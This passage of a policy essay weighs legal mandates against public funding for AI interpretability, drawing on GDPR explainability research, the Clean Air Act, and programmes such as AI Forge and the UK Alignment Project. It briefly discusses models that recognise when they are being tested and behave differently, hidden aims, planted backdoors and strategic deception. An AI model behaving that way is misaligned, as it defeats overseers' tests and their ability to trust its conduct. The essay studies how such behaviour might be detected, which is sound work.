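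Some researchers clearly had the law in mind. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, designed interactive explanations around the GDPR. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), credits the regulation's Article 22 with introducing a right of explanation. Another, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), extends that right to any decision computed by an autonomous system, which is far broader than the text of the law. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had already argued, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. Researchers may therefore have responded as much to their beliefs about the law as to the law itself.

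Jacovi's citation counts suggest that few computer scientists working on explainability studied the legal details. A 2016 paper by Goodman and Flaxman on the "right to explanation" was the third most cited of the explainability papers that the database classed as mathematics. But computer scientists writing about explainability rarely cited legal scholarship. The percentages in Jacovi's table suggest only about 54 such citations, 24 of them to one article, *Accountable Algorithms*. These counts would miss papers that cite the regulation directly.

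Interest in explainable AI also had other likely causes besides the law. The US defence research agency DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR, and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning briefed potential bidders in August 2016 (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, trace the programme to the success of machine-learning systems that could not explain their decisions to users. Deep learning made such systems common and would have created a demand for explanations under any law.

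Part of the growth may also have come from older fields adopting a new label. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, a long-established way of reasoning with degrees of truth. Jacovi found exponential growth in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the final decision, so Article 22 would seldom apply.

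The GDPR probably gave many researchers a reason to work on explanations, but counting papers by year cannot separate its effect from other causes of the growth. A better test would compare fields the law covered, such as automated lending, with fields it did not, or European research groups with others.

### Explanations that left the box closed

Wachter and colleagues built a method to help people affected by a decision. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused loan applicant what would have changed the answer, for example that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough. If a model *f* refuses an applicant with details *x*, the method looks for the most similar details *x′* that it would accept:

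minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = "accept"

Here *d* measures how different the two sets of details are. Anyone who can try different inputs and read the outputs can use this method, so the applicant can protect its trade secrets and does not have to describe millions of variables.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, later favoured something similar in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The ruling came almost nine years after the EU adopted the law, so much of the research was done before anyone had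 an authoritative account of what the law required.

Other methods seem to have met the legal need poorly. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a refused loan. Two came from SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each detail contributed. One covered all decisions and the other a single decision. DICE gave counterfactuals, and LORE gave rules. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for checking whether a decision was lawful. DICE was the only tool that a majority, and a small one, thought would help customers contest a decision.

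The study was small, but its participants specialised in the law on automated decisions, and ordinary customers would probably have struggled more. Software developers' choices didn't follow the experts' preferences either. By February 2024 they had downloaded the SHAP package 193 million times and the DICE package 1.5 million times. Developers use SHAP for many purposes besides legal compliance, which suggests that the law was not the main influence on their choice.

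Researchers also seldom checked whether their explanations helped anyone. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a human study. Some of the other papers were probably not meant for lay readers, but the share is still remarkably low given that the field's purpose is to produce explanations.

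SHAP, DICE and LORE, as State and colleagues used them, all work from a model's inputs and outputs, so they would not help a regulator find a hidden aim that had not yet affected the outputs. This isn't a failure of the GDPR, which was not written for that purpose. But anyone who cites the GDPR as proof that regulation advances interpretability has to explain why such a prominent demand for explanations did so little to reveal how models work internally.

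### How exhaust limits forced a new technology

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a better example of a law that changed what companies invented. It required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No existing technology met those limits, and the law did not specify what technology to use (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). Economists call this technology-forcing regulation.

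Carmakers had little commercial reason to act first. Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual customers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, and he concluded that government had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

Lee and colleagues identified 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade to fewer than fifty a year, and rose again from the late 1980s as stricter rules returned. The researchers then estimated how closely patenting followed the strictness of the rules. In simplified form, their model is

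expected patents in year t = exp(a + b × C + other factors)

where *C* is the cost of emission equipment per car in the previous year, or averaged over the previous three. They estimated *b* separately for each period. It was clearly positive for 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress set demanding new limits. It was weakly negative for 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the original ones. Overall patenting in car technology did not explain the pattern.

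The data begin in 1970, so they cannot show how much the act increased patenting. Equipment costs are also an imperfect measure of how strict the law was, because they rise when companies install new inventions. Still, patenting rose, fell and rose again roughly in step with the law. Carmakers introduced catalytic converters in 1975 and more advanced ones in 1981. By about 2001, all new cars had equipment that could cut the three pollutants by more than 95%.

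Because the law left the method open, companies tried several. Honda and Chrysler developed new engines, while Ford and General Motors used different designs of converter. Suppliers, including makers of catalysts and ceramics, also patented more when the rules tightened. Most carmakers had at first preferred to modify their engines, and Lee and colleagues think they accepted the converter only because the limits were so strict.

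An inventor named Houdry had already built a catalytic converter, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. It did not work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold. Congress knew the technology was not ready, but engineers could see which problems they had to solve.

The EPA could postpone the deadlines by a year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to postpone them. Carmakers eventually got until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for the other two pollutants, along with a looser limit on nitrogen oxides. Even so, the interim limits for 1975 were strict enough to bring the first converters to market.

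### Could a rule do the same for interpretability?

The car example suggests that a technology-forcing rule needs a measurable target, a credible deadline and a feasible route. Some interpretability tasks meet these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Car exhaust | Detecting one known kind of misconduct | Ruling out any hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams of pollutant per mile | Share of known cases caught, and false alarms | None |
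| Credible deadline | Strict dates, later postponed | Possible if the target is within reach | Likely to become a ban or a waiver |
| Feasible route | An earlier converter with known defects | Probes that already work on some tasks | None known |

Even in the middle column, the comparison with cars is imperfect. The limit on exhaust applied to the harm itself, so any invention that reduced exhaust helped carmakers comply. A required detection rate would apply to a measuring instrument, as if Congress had required better exhaust meters in the hope of getting cleaner cars. A better detector makes a model safer only if someone acts on its alarms.

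A regulator could try to avoid this problem by limiting deceptive behaviour and letting companies decide how to meet the limit. But companies would then choose the cheapest way to pass, which might be to train the model on situations like those in the test. Carmakers also tried the less radical option first, and Volkswagen later programmed its cars to recognise when they were being tested. A limit on deceptive behaviour would pull research towards interpretability only if the regulator could detect such shortcuts and other methods were not enough to meet the limit.

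The regulator would also have to judge whether a company that missed a deadline could have done better. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the 1970 limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles", which turned out to be wrong. AI companies might exaggerate in the same way, or they might be right. The EPA's hearings suggest that if no method met the target in time, the regulator could grant a short suspension, but only after questioning developers and independent researchers about what they had tried, so that it learned something even if it gave companies more time.

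Earlier work cited by Lee and colleagues suggests that very strict rules may discourage investment, because companies fear choosing a design that loses to a rival. Interpretability researchers already risk choosing a method that loses out, as happened with sparse autoencoders. The converter also took five years to reach the market after the act, whereas a new AI model can appear within months and make an old target irrelevant.

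The best first target for a requirement may be how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. Developers have a practical reason to measure this, and they can already do so partially by suppressing the model's representation of being tested. Nanda and his team note that the difficulty is ruling out side effects of the suppression. This is a specific technical problem that a deadline might help to solve, unlike proving that a model has no hidden aim.

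### How researchers choose their goals without a rule

Researchers have already begun to judge their work by its usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, describes starting with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then choosing a proxy task, a smaller problem on today's models that gives measurable feedback on progress. For example, if the goal is to stop models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model.

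Nanda and his team try the simplest methods first. They recount that this would have served researchers well with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the best way to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested used a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. A rule that rewarded technical sophistication would have favoured sparse autoencoders over the simpler method.

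Proxy tasks can mislead too. One example in the team's essay is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now", and so scores perfectly on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and to change the task when it does. But a company would have to keep meeting a legal target until an agency or legislature changed it, even if its own researchers no longer thought the target served the goal.

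Orgad and colleagues similarly argued in May 2026 that the field should judge its work by "actionability". They call a finding actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well researchers have tested that action. Actionability is close to safety-relevant understanding, although it also includes findings that help models perform better.

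Orgad and colleagues blame weak incentives for much of interpretability's limited impact. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In other branches of machine learning, a new method must improve results on established benchmarks, which acts as a "forcing function". Interpretability has no agreed equivalent, so they want researchers to create one by rewarding useful work and agreeing on how to evaluate it.

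A legal requirement could supply some of that pressure. If developers had to report which decisions their findings changed, they would have a reason to fund work that changed decisions. The requirement would help most at companies that had invested little, because the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned towards practical work without a mandate. But a company might change trivial decisions just to have something to report, so an evaluator would need to ask what the company would have done without the finding.

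Orgad and colleagues propose that methods for policy work should be legible to non-experts and make oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. Those are sensible aims for a research community, but they carry a risk under a mandate, because the method that saved a company the most money would be one that never gave a reason to pause. A regulator would have to weigh the savings against the faults that the method missed.

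### Research with no known use yet

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its immediate usefulness. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet know which techniques will prove useful. They accept that such work is necessary and ask only that the field keep track of what it eventually makes possible. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's approach, also objects to measuring success by whether a chosen downstream metric improves.

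A commenter on the essay by Nanda and his team asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He also complained that most of the AI safety field was aiming to "write a really persuasive memo to send to politicians", though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than that. A mandate would make this worry more serious, since companies would have to satisfy officials.

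Other commenters defended the practical approach. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Orgad and colleagues give examples that partly support both sides. The discovery that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, matching keys to values, led to methods for editing what a model knows, which might help developers remove dangerous knowledge. Research on induction heads, parts of a model that help it learn from examples in its prompt, mainly helped developers build better models by influencing the design of a new architecture called Mamba.

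Google DeepMind's team allows exploratory projects but aims to limit each one to about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a proxy task that could confirm what they found. If they can't find one, they move on. The team still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, including a hidden goal that researchers had planted. A company would get no credit for that ability under a compliance test that specifies the fault in advance.

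A requirement would compete with open-ended research for researchers and computing power, and a company facing a filing deadline would probably cut the open-ended work first. Making companies report a discovery for every exploratory project would only encourage them to exaggerate. A rule could do more for open-ended research by giving outside researchers supervised access to models. Those researchers would still need funding, and grants are a better way to provide it than a compliance rule.

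## Would public funding do more than a mandate?

Grants can pay for open-ended research, but they cannot make a company use the results. If companies spend too little on interpretability, the right balance between grants and a mandate depends on why they do.

### Why companies might spend too little

A company that develops a better way to find faults in its models cannot keep all the benefit, because its researchers publish their work or leave for competitors. Suppose a method would cost $10 million to develop and save each of five companies $6 million in debugging. The industry would save $30 million, but a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $4 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay.

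Much of the harm from a faulty model also falls on people outside the company. Suppose the method now exists, and using it before a release costs $1 million. On average, it prevents $5 million in losses to everyone else but only $500,000 in losses to the company, so the company saves money by skipping the test.

Research grants can correct the shortage of research because they fund knowledge that every company can use. They do much less to get companies to run finished tests they would rather avoid, which is the problem a mandate corrects. The government could subsidise the tests, but a subsidy is unlikely to cover the profit a company could lose if the results forced it to delay a release.

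The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank, argues that private companies concentrate on commercial applications and so neglect interpretability, robustness and security. In August 2026 it added that competition could push companies to keep up with rivals' capabilities rather than invest in monitoring and controlling their models.

Companies have reasons to pay for interpretability research themselves. It helps them debug their products, and Amodei expects it to help Anthropic sell to industries that need to explain their decisions. A company can also protect its investment by keeping a useful tool secret, but its competitors must then repeat the work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund research on their models' internals without a mandate.

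These motives are much stronger for some questions than for others. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer errors on loan applications, but it has little reason to pay extra for evidence about a hidden aim that might appear once in 100,000 conversations. Companies also gain little from publishing failed experiments or checking whether a method works on a rival's model. Public money would add more in these areas than in work that companies would do anyway.

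### Three proposals for public money

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, the Institute for Progress proposed an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. Researchers would systematically map how current models process information to produce particular abilities. Defence and intelligence agencies would describe the kinds of interpretability they needed. The government would offer separate prizes for new techniques in different kinds of work, such as finding circuits and visualising concepts, and promise to buy tools that met its criteria.

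Prizes work best when the judges can recognise a winner. In Mahale's study, equally defensible analyses of one small model's circuits gave contradictory results, which suggests that a prize for finding circuits would be hard to judge. Elsewhere in its submission, the Institute for Progress suggests a prize for reliable open models that come with "positive proof that they have no back doors", meaning hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to judge such a proof. A prize for detecting planted flaws would be more practical, because the organisers would know which flaws had been planted.

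Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked the same administration for three things:

- sustained funding for interpretability research
- a working group on interpretability and control standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- computing power that federal agencies would build and reserve for interpretability researchers

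They complained mainly about access. They wrote that research on reasoning models had concentrated on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI did not let anyone study the internal calculations of its superior models. Grants alone would not have given researchers access to those models.

The proposed solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing system that lets researchers study a model without copying it. A researcher sends code to the computers that hold the weights, where it runs alongside the model and can read or change its internal activity. The provider monitors the work and limits how much data leaves. Many research groups could use this form of supervised white-box access at once, but a closed model's developer would first have to agree to take part.

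Bau directs NDIF, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both could benefit from the funding they recommend. They also predict that companies that make AI understandable will dominate the industry, much as Google overtook the internet provider AOL by making the web easier to use. If they are right, investors should be eager to fund interpretability without government help. Bau and colleagues answer that start-ups cannot build on models they cannot inspect, and that uncertainty about access deters investors. These are better reasons to open models to researchers than to subsidise companies.

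The most detailed plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo that cites both submissions. Under this plan, the White House would first name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its research plan, the budget office would tell agencies to follow it, and the agencies would ask Congress for money. They could spend it on grants and prizes, give tax credits to companies that do interpretability research or adopt interpretable AI, or be the first to buy new tools.

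The federation also wants agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. Government experts would attack a model to find weaknesses relevant to national security, and interpretability researchers would then help fix them. This would give researchers a concrete problem and let the government contribute knowledge that companies lack. The agreements might also provide access to closed models, depending on the terms.

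Finally, agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses would favour interpretable systems by counting poor understanding of a model as part of its cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a better-understood one for $11 million. If the agency adds 15% to the opaque bid for the risk, it would treat that bid as $11.5 million and choose the better-understood system.

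The agency would need a defensible reason for choosing 15%, and the federation acknowledges that nobody can yet rank systems by interpretability. It thinks Amodei's disclosure rule could help but might not provide enough information for a ranking. It also thinks developing standard measures might be premature. Until such measures exist, a purchasing preference would probably reward the company that presents its interpretability work most impressively.

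### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

The administration adopted part of this agenda in July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* included a section on investing in interpretability, control and robustness. According to CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, the stated reason was that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. The plan called for a programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. Breaking Defense points out that the plan recommended actions rather than ordering them.

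Some commentators doubted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would lead to much. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability among the areas that might need more federal involvement. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was "gutting" the National Science Foundation while relying on the agency for much of the plan's work.

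The programme, AI Forge, nevertheless went ahead. In January 2026 its organisers met eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 of them, five under each of the plan's three headings. DARPA published the list in June and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses.

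Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated guide that lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so every company could use them. That makes AI Forge a good way to fund research that no single company wants to pay for.

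Some of the interpretability money may not go towards understanding models' internals. DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making AI systems' behaviour, decisions and impacts understandable. One of its five interpretability problems is to trace the causes of failures "without access to model internals", and another is about evaluating AI systems that make scientific discoveries. The most relevant is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. A good answer would also help a safety regulator, but DARPA's priority is soldiers and intelligence officers who have to rely on the systems.

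The one-year limit may also rule out some of the research that needs public money most. A team could build and test a probe in a year, but it would struggle to develop a new theory of how networks represent goals. Universities can apply again roughly every six months, but that falls far short of the sustained funding that Bau and colleagues requested.

### How much has anyone spent?

Britain has published clearer figures than the United States. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million fund for research on AI security. The larger Alignment Project followed in July with £15 million, or about $20 million at the exchange rate used in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million for 60 projects in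 eight countries, or about £450,000 per project. The Alignment Project funds all kinds of alignment research, and the government does not specify how much goes to interpretability.

The government also promised a second round that summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers could not have relied on the fund to employ staff for several years.

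OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences also supported it, but the government does not say how much each gave. The leading laboratories also do not appear to publish their interpretability budgets, so outsiders cannot calculate the field's total funding. A disclosure rule could require laboratories to report these budgets, which would help governments avoid paying for work that companies already do.

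The available figures still show how small these programmes are beside general spending on AI:

- The NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*.
- Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or about £400 million a year.
- The US military requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure in the 2027 budget, according to the news site Defence Blog.

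Ten AI Forge awards of $1.5 million in one round would total $15 million. The military's infrastructure request is 280 times as large. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million at Transformer's exchange rate. A developer with a budget of $1 billion a year for AI research would spend that much in 13 days.

These comparisons do not show how much governments should spend. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than training a probe, so safety research can be useful on a much smaller budget. If Anthropic and Accenture carry out their plans for embedded evaluation, each will spend about $200 million a year. That is far more than either government programme provides, but it would pay for evaluating models rather than developing the science.

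### How the tools compare

A government can pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed, or promise to pay only for a result. The table compares the main types of public funding with a mandate to produce interpretability evidence.

| Tool | Speed | Who chooses the problem | Access to frontier models | If the science fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Months to choose projects, often a year or more for results | The funding agency, or researchers if the call is open | Whatever companies agree to provide | The government loses the money but may learn why |
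| Prizes | Quick to announce, with no certain date for a result | The organiser, while entrants choose the method | None unless the organiser arranges it | The government keeps the prize and entrants bear their costs |
| Shared computing | Months for cloud credits, longer for new machines | Mostly the researchers | Open models, and closed ones whose developers take part | Other researchers can use the machines |
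| Guaranteed purchases | Slow, because suppliers must first build a product | The buyer | Suppliers must negotiate it, unless the contract provides it | The government buys nothing |
| Mandate | Months or years to pass and take effect | The legislature or regulator | The law can compel it | The rule becomes a ban, a waiver or paperwork |

Neither grants nor mandates are reliably fast. Britain's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and made its first awards less than seven months later. The American programme took more than ten months just to get from the Action Plan to its request for universities' ideas. Since each project can last a year, some of the first results may not arrive until late 2027. California's frontier AI law took effect within months of passing, but the main duties in New York's law, passed in 2025, do not begin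 until January 2027.

Prizes and guaranteed purchases protect taxpayers by making researchers bear the risk of failure. Suppose the government offers $50 million for a good detector of planted flaws, the work costs each team $8 million, and there is a 20% chance somebody will succeed. One team working alone can expect to win $10 million, so it may enter. If three equally good teams compete and the overall chance stays at 20%, each can expect to win about $3.3 million, which is less than the work costs, and should stay out. A well-funded laboratory might enter anyway for the prestige, but a university group without $8 million could not. Small grants to promising teams, followed by a prize for the best result, would partly solve this problem.

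Subsidies to companies could replace money the companies would have spent anyway. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to contract with frontier developers, for instance to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. If a company had planned to spend $10 million on this computing, it could accept a $5 million subsidy and cut its own contribution to $5 million. The public would then pay half the bill and get no additional research. A contract could require the company to maintain its earlier spending, but CAISI would need to see the company's accounts to check that it had.

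### Can grants open closed models?

Grants can pay for researchers, but the researchers still need models to study. Public funding can accomplish a good deal without the companies' help, because some models are open. In one study, researchers planted an obsession with a fictional dessert in open models, so anyone can repeat their work. Research on open models can also identify methods that fail, which are poor candidates for a legal requirement. But a regulator will eventually need to know whether a successful method works on the closed models it oversees, and research on open models can't settle that.

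AI Forge is meant to give university teams access to frontier models and computing, initially through the cloud. In its guide, GovSignals advises applicants to estimate the "compute or model credits" they will need. Ordinary credits buy only answers to prompts, but researchers need a model's internal activity to train a probe. DARPA does not specify in its list of problems whether participants will be able to read this activity in closed models. If they cannot, the programme may support more behavioural research than its title suggests.

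Governments could instead use public money to buy access. CAISI could require white-box access in its research contracts, or the military could require it when buying a model. DARPA argues that AI Forge lets companies improve their credibility on national security and draw on university talent, so some companies may agree to give access. The Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies.

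A publicly funded program depends on companies wanting what the government offers. The companies with the most worrying models might be the least willing to take part, and a developer could withdraw when researchers found something embarrassing. Only a law can make an unwilling developer take part. It could require the largest developers to let approved researchers run experiments on their models through a system like NDIF, without requiring any interpretability result.

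### Can mandates create a science?

A legislature can require companies to file evidence, but it cannot make an unsolved problem solvable by a certain date. Carmakers in 1970 had a flawed catalytic converter to improve, but AI companies have no comparable starting point for showing that a model has no hidden aim. If regulators required companies to show this now, they would have to block every frontier model, exempt every company or accept evidence that did not support the claim. The last would be the most dangerous, because officials and the public might believe the claim.

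This objection is weaker for narrower requirements. Developers can already suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and report the results with their uncertainties. A mandate could give a company that has never tried this a reason to hire people who can, and their work might improve the method. But a mandate would do little for a different approach that might take ten years to develop.

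Public funders can choose badly too. A government could have put most of its interpretability grants into sparse autoencoders in 2024, just before they fell out of favour. But the researchers it funded could have moved to other methods when their grants ended, without waiting for a legislature to amend a statute. That flexibility is especially useful while researchers still disagree about which methods work.

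### Paying for the test before requiring it

Public funding and a mandate would work best together if the government first funded a way to judge interpretability methods. Certifying a detector could take 358 altered models, which no company would want to build for its competitors' benefit. If each model cost $20,000 to make and check, the set would cost about $7.2 million, roughly as much as five AI Forge projects at the first-round limit. An independent laboratory could use the set to compare methods from universities and companies, and regularly replace the planted flaws so that nobody could practise on them.

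Meanwhile, the law could require companies to disclose what they already do and to give the testing laboratory and funded researchers supervised access, since neither requirement depends on better science. Once a method had passed the laboratory's test, government agencies could require it for the models they buy. That would reveal practical problems on a small number of contracts before a staged rule extended the requirement to every frontier developer. Agencies should keep funding competing methods after that, or researchers would have little reason to try to improve on the approved one.

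Developers could pay for much of this. If ten companies each spent $1 billion a year on AI research, a 1% levy on that spending would raise $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round. The levy would stop companies from leaving the cost of shared research to their rivals, and an independent body could choose the projects. Companies would object that they already fund interpretability. The law could therefore let them deduct spending on results they published openly, provided an auditor checked that they had not relabelled ordinary debugging as interpretability research.

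A requirement that takes effect only when a method passes a test will never take effect if the testing stops, so the testing needs secure funding. A government that wanted to avoid regulating companies could cut the laboratory's budget and then cite the lack of proven methods as a reason to wait. The law that creates the requirement should therefore also fund the testing, at least until the requirement takes effect.
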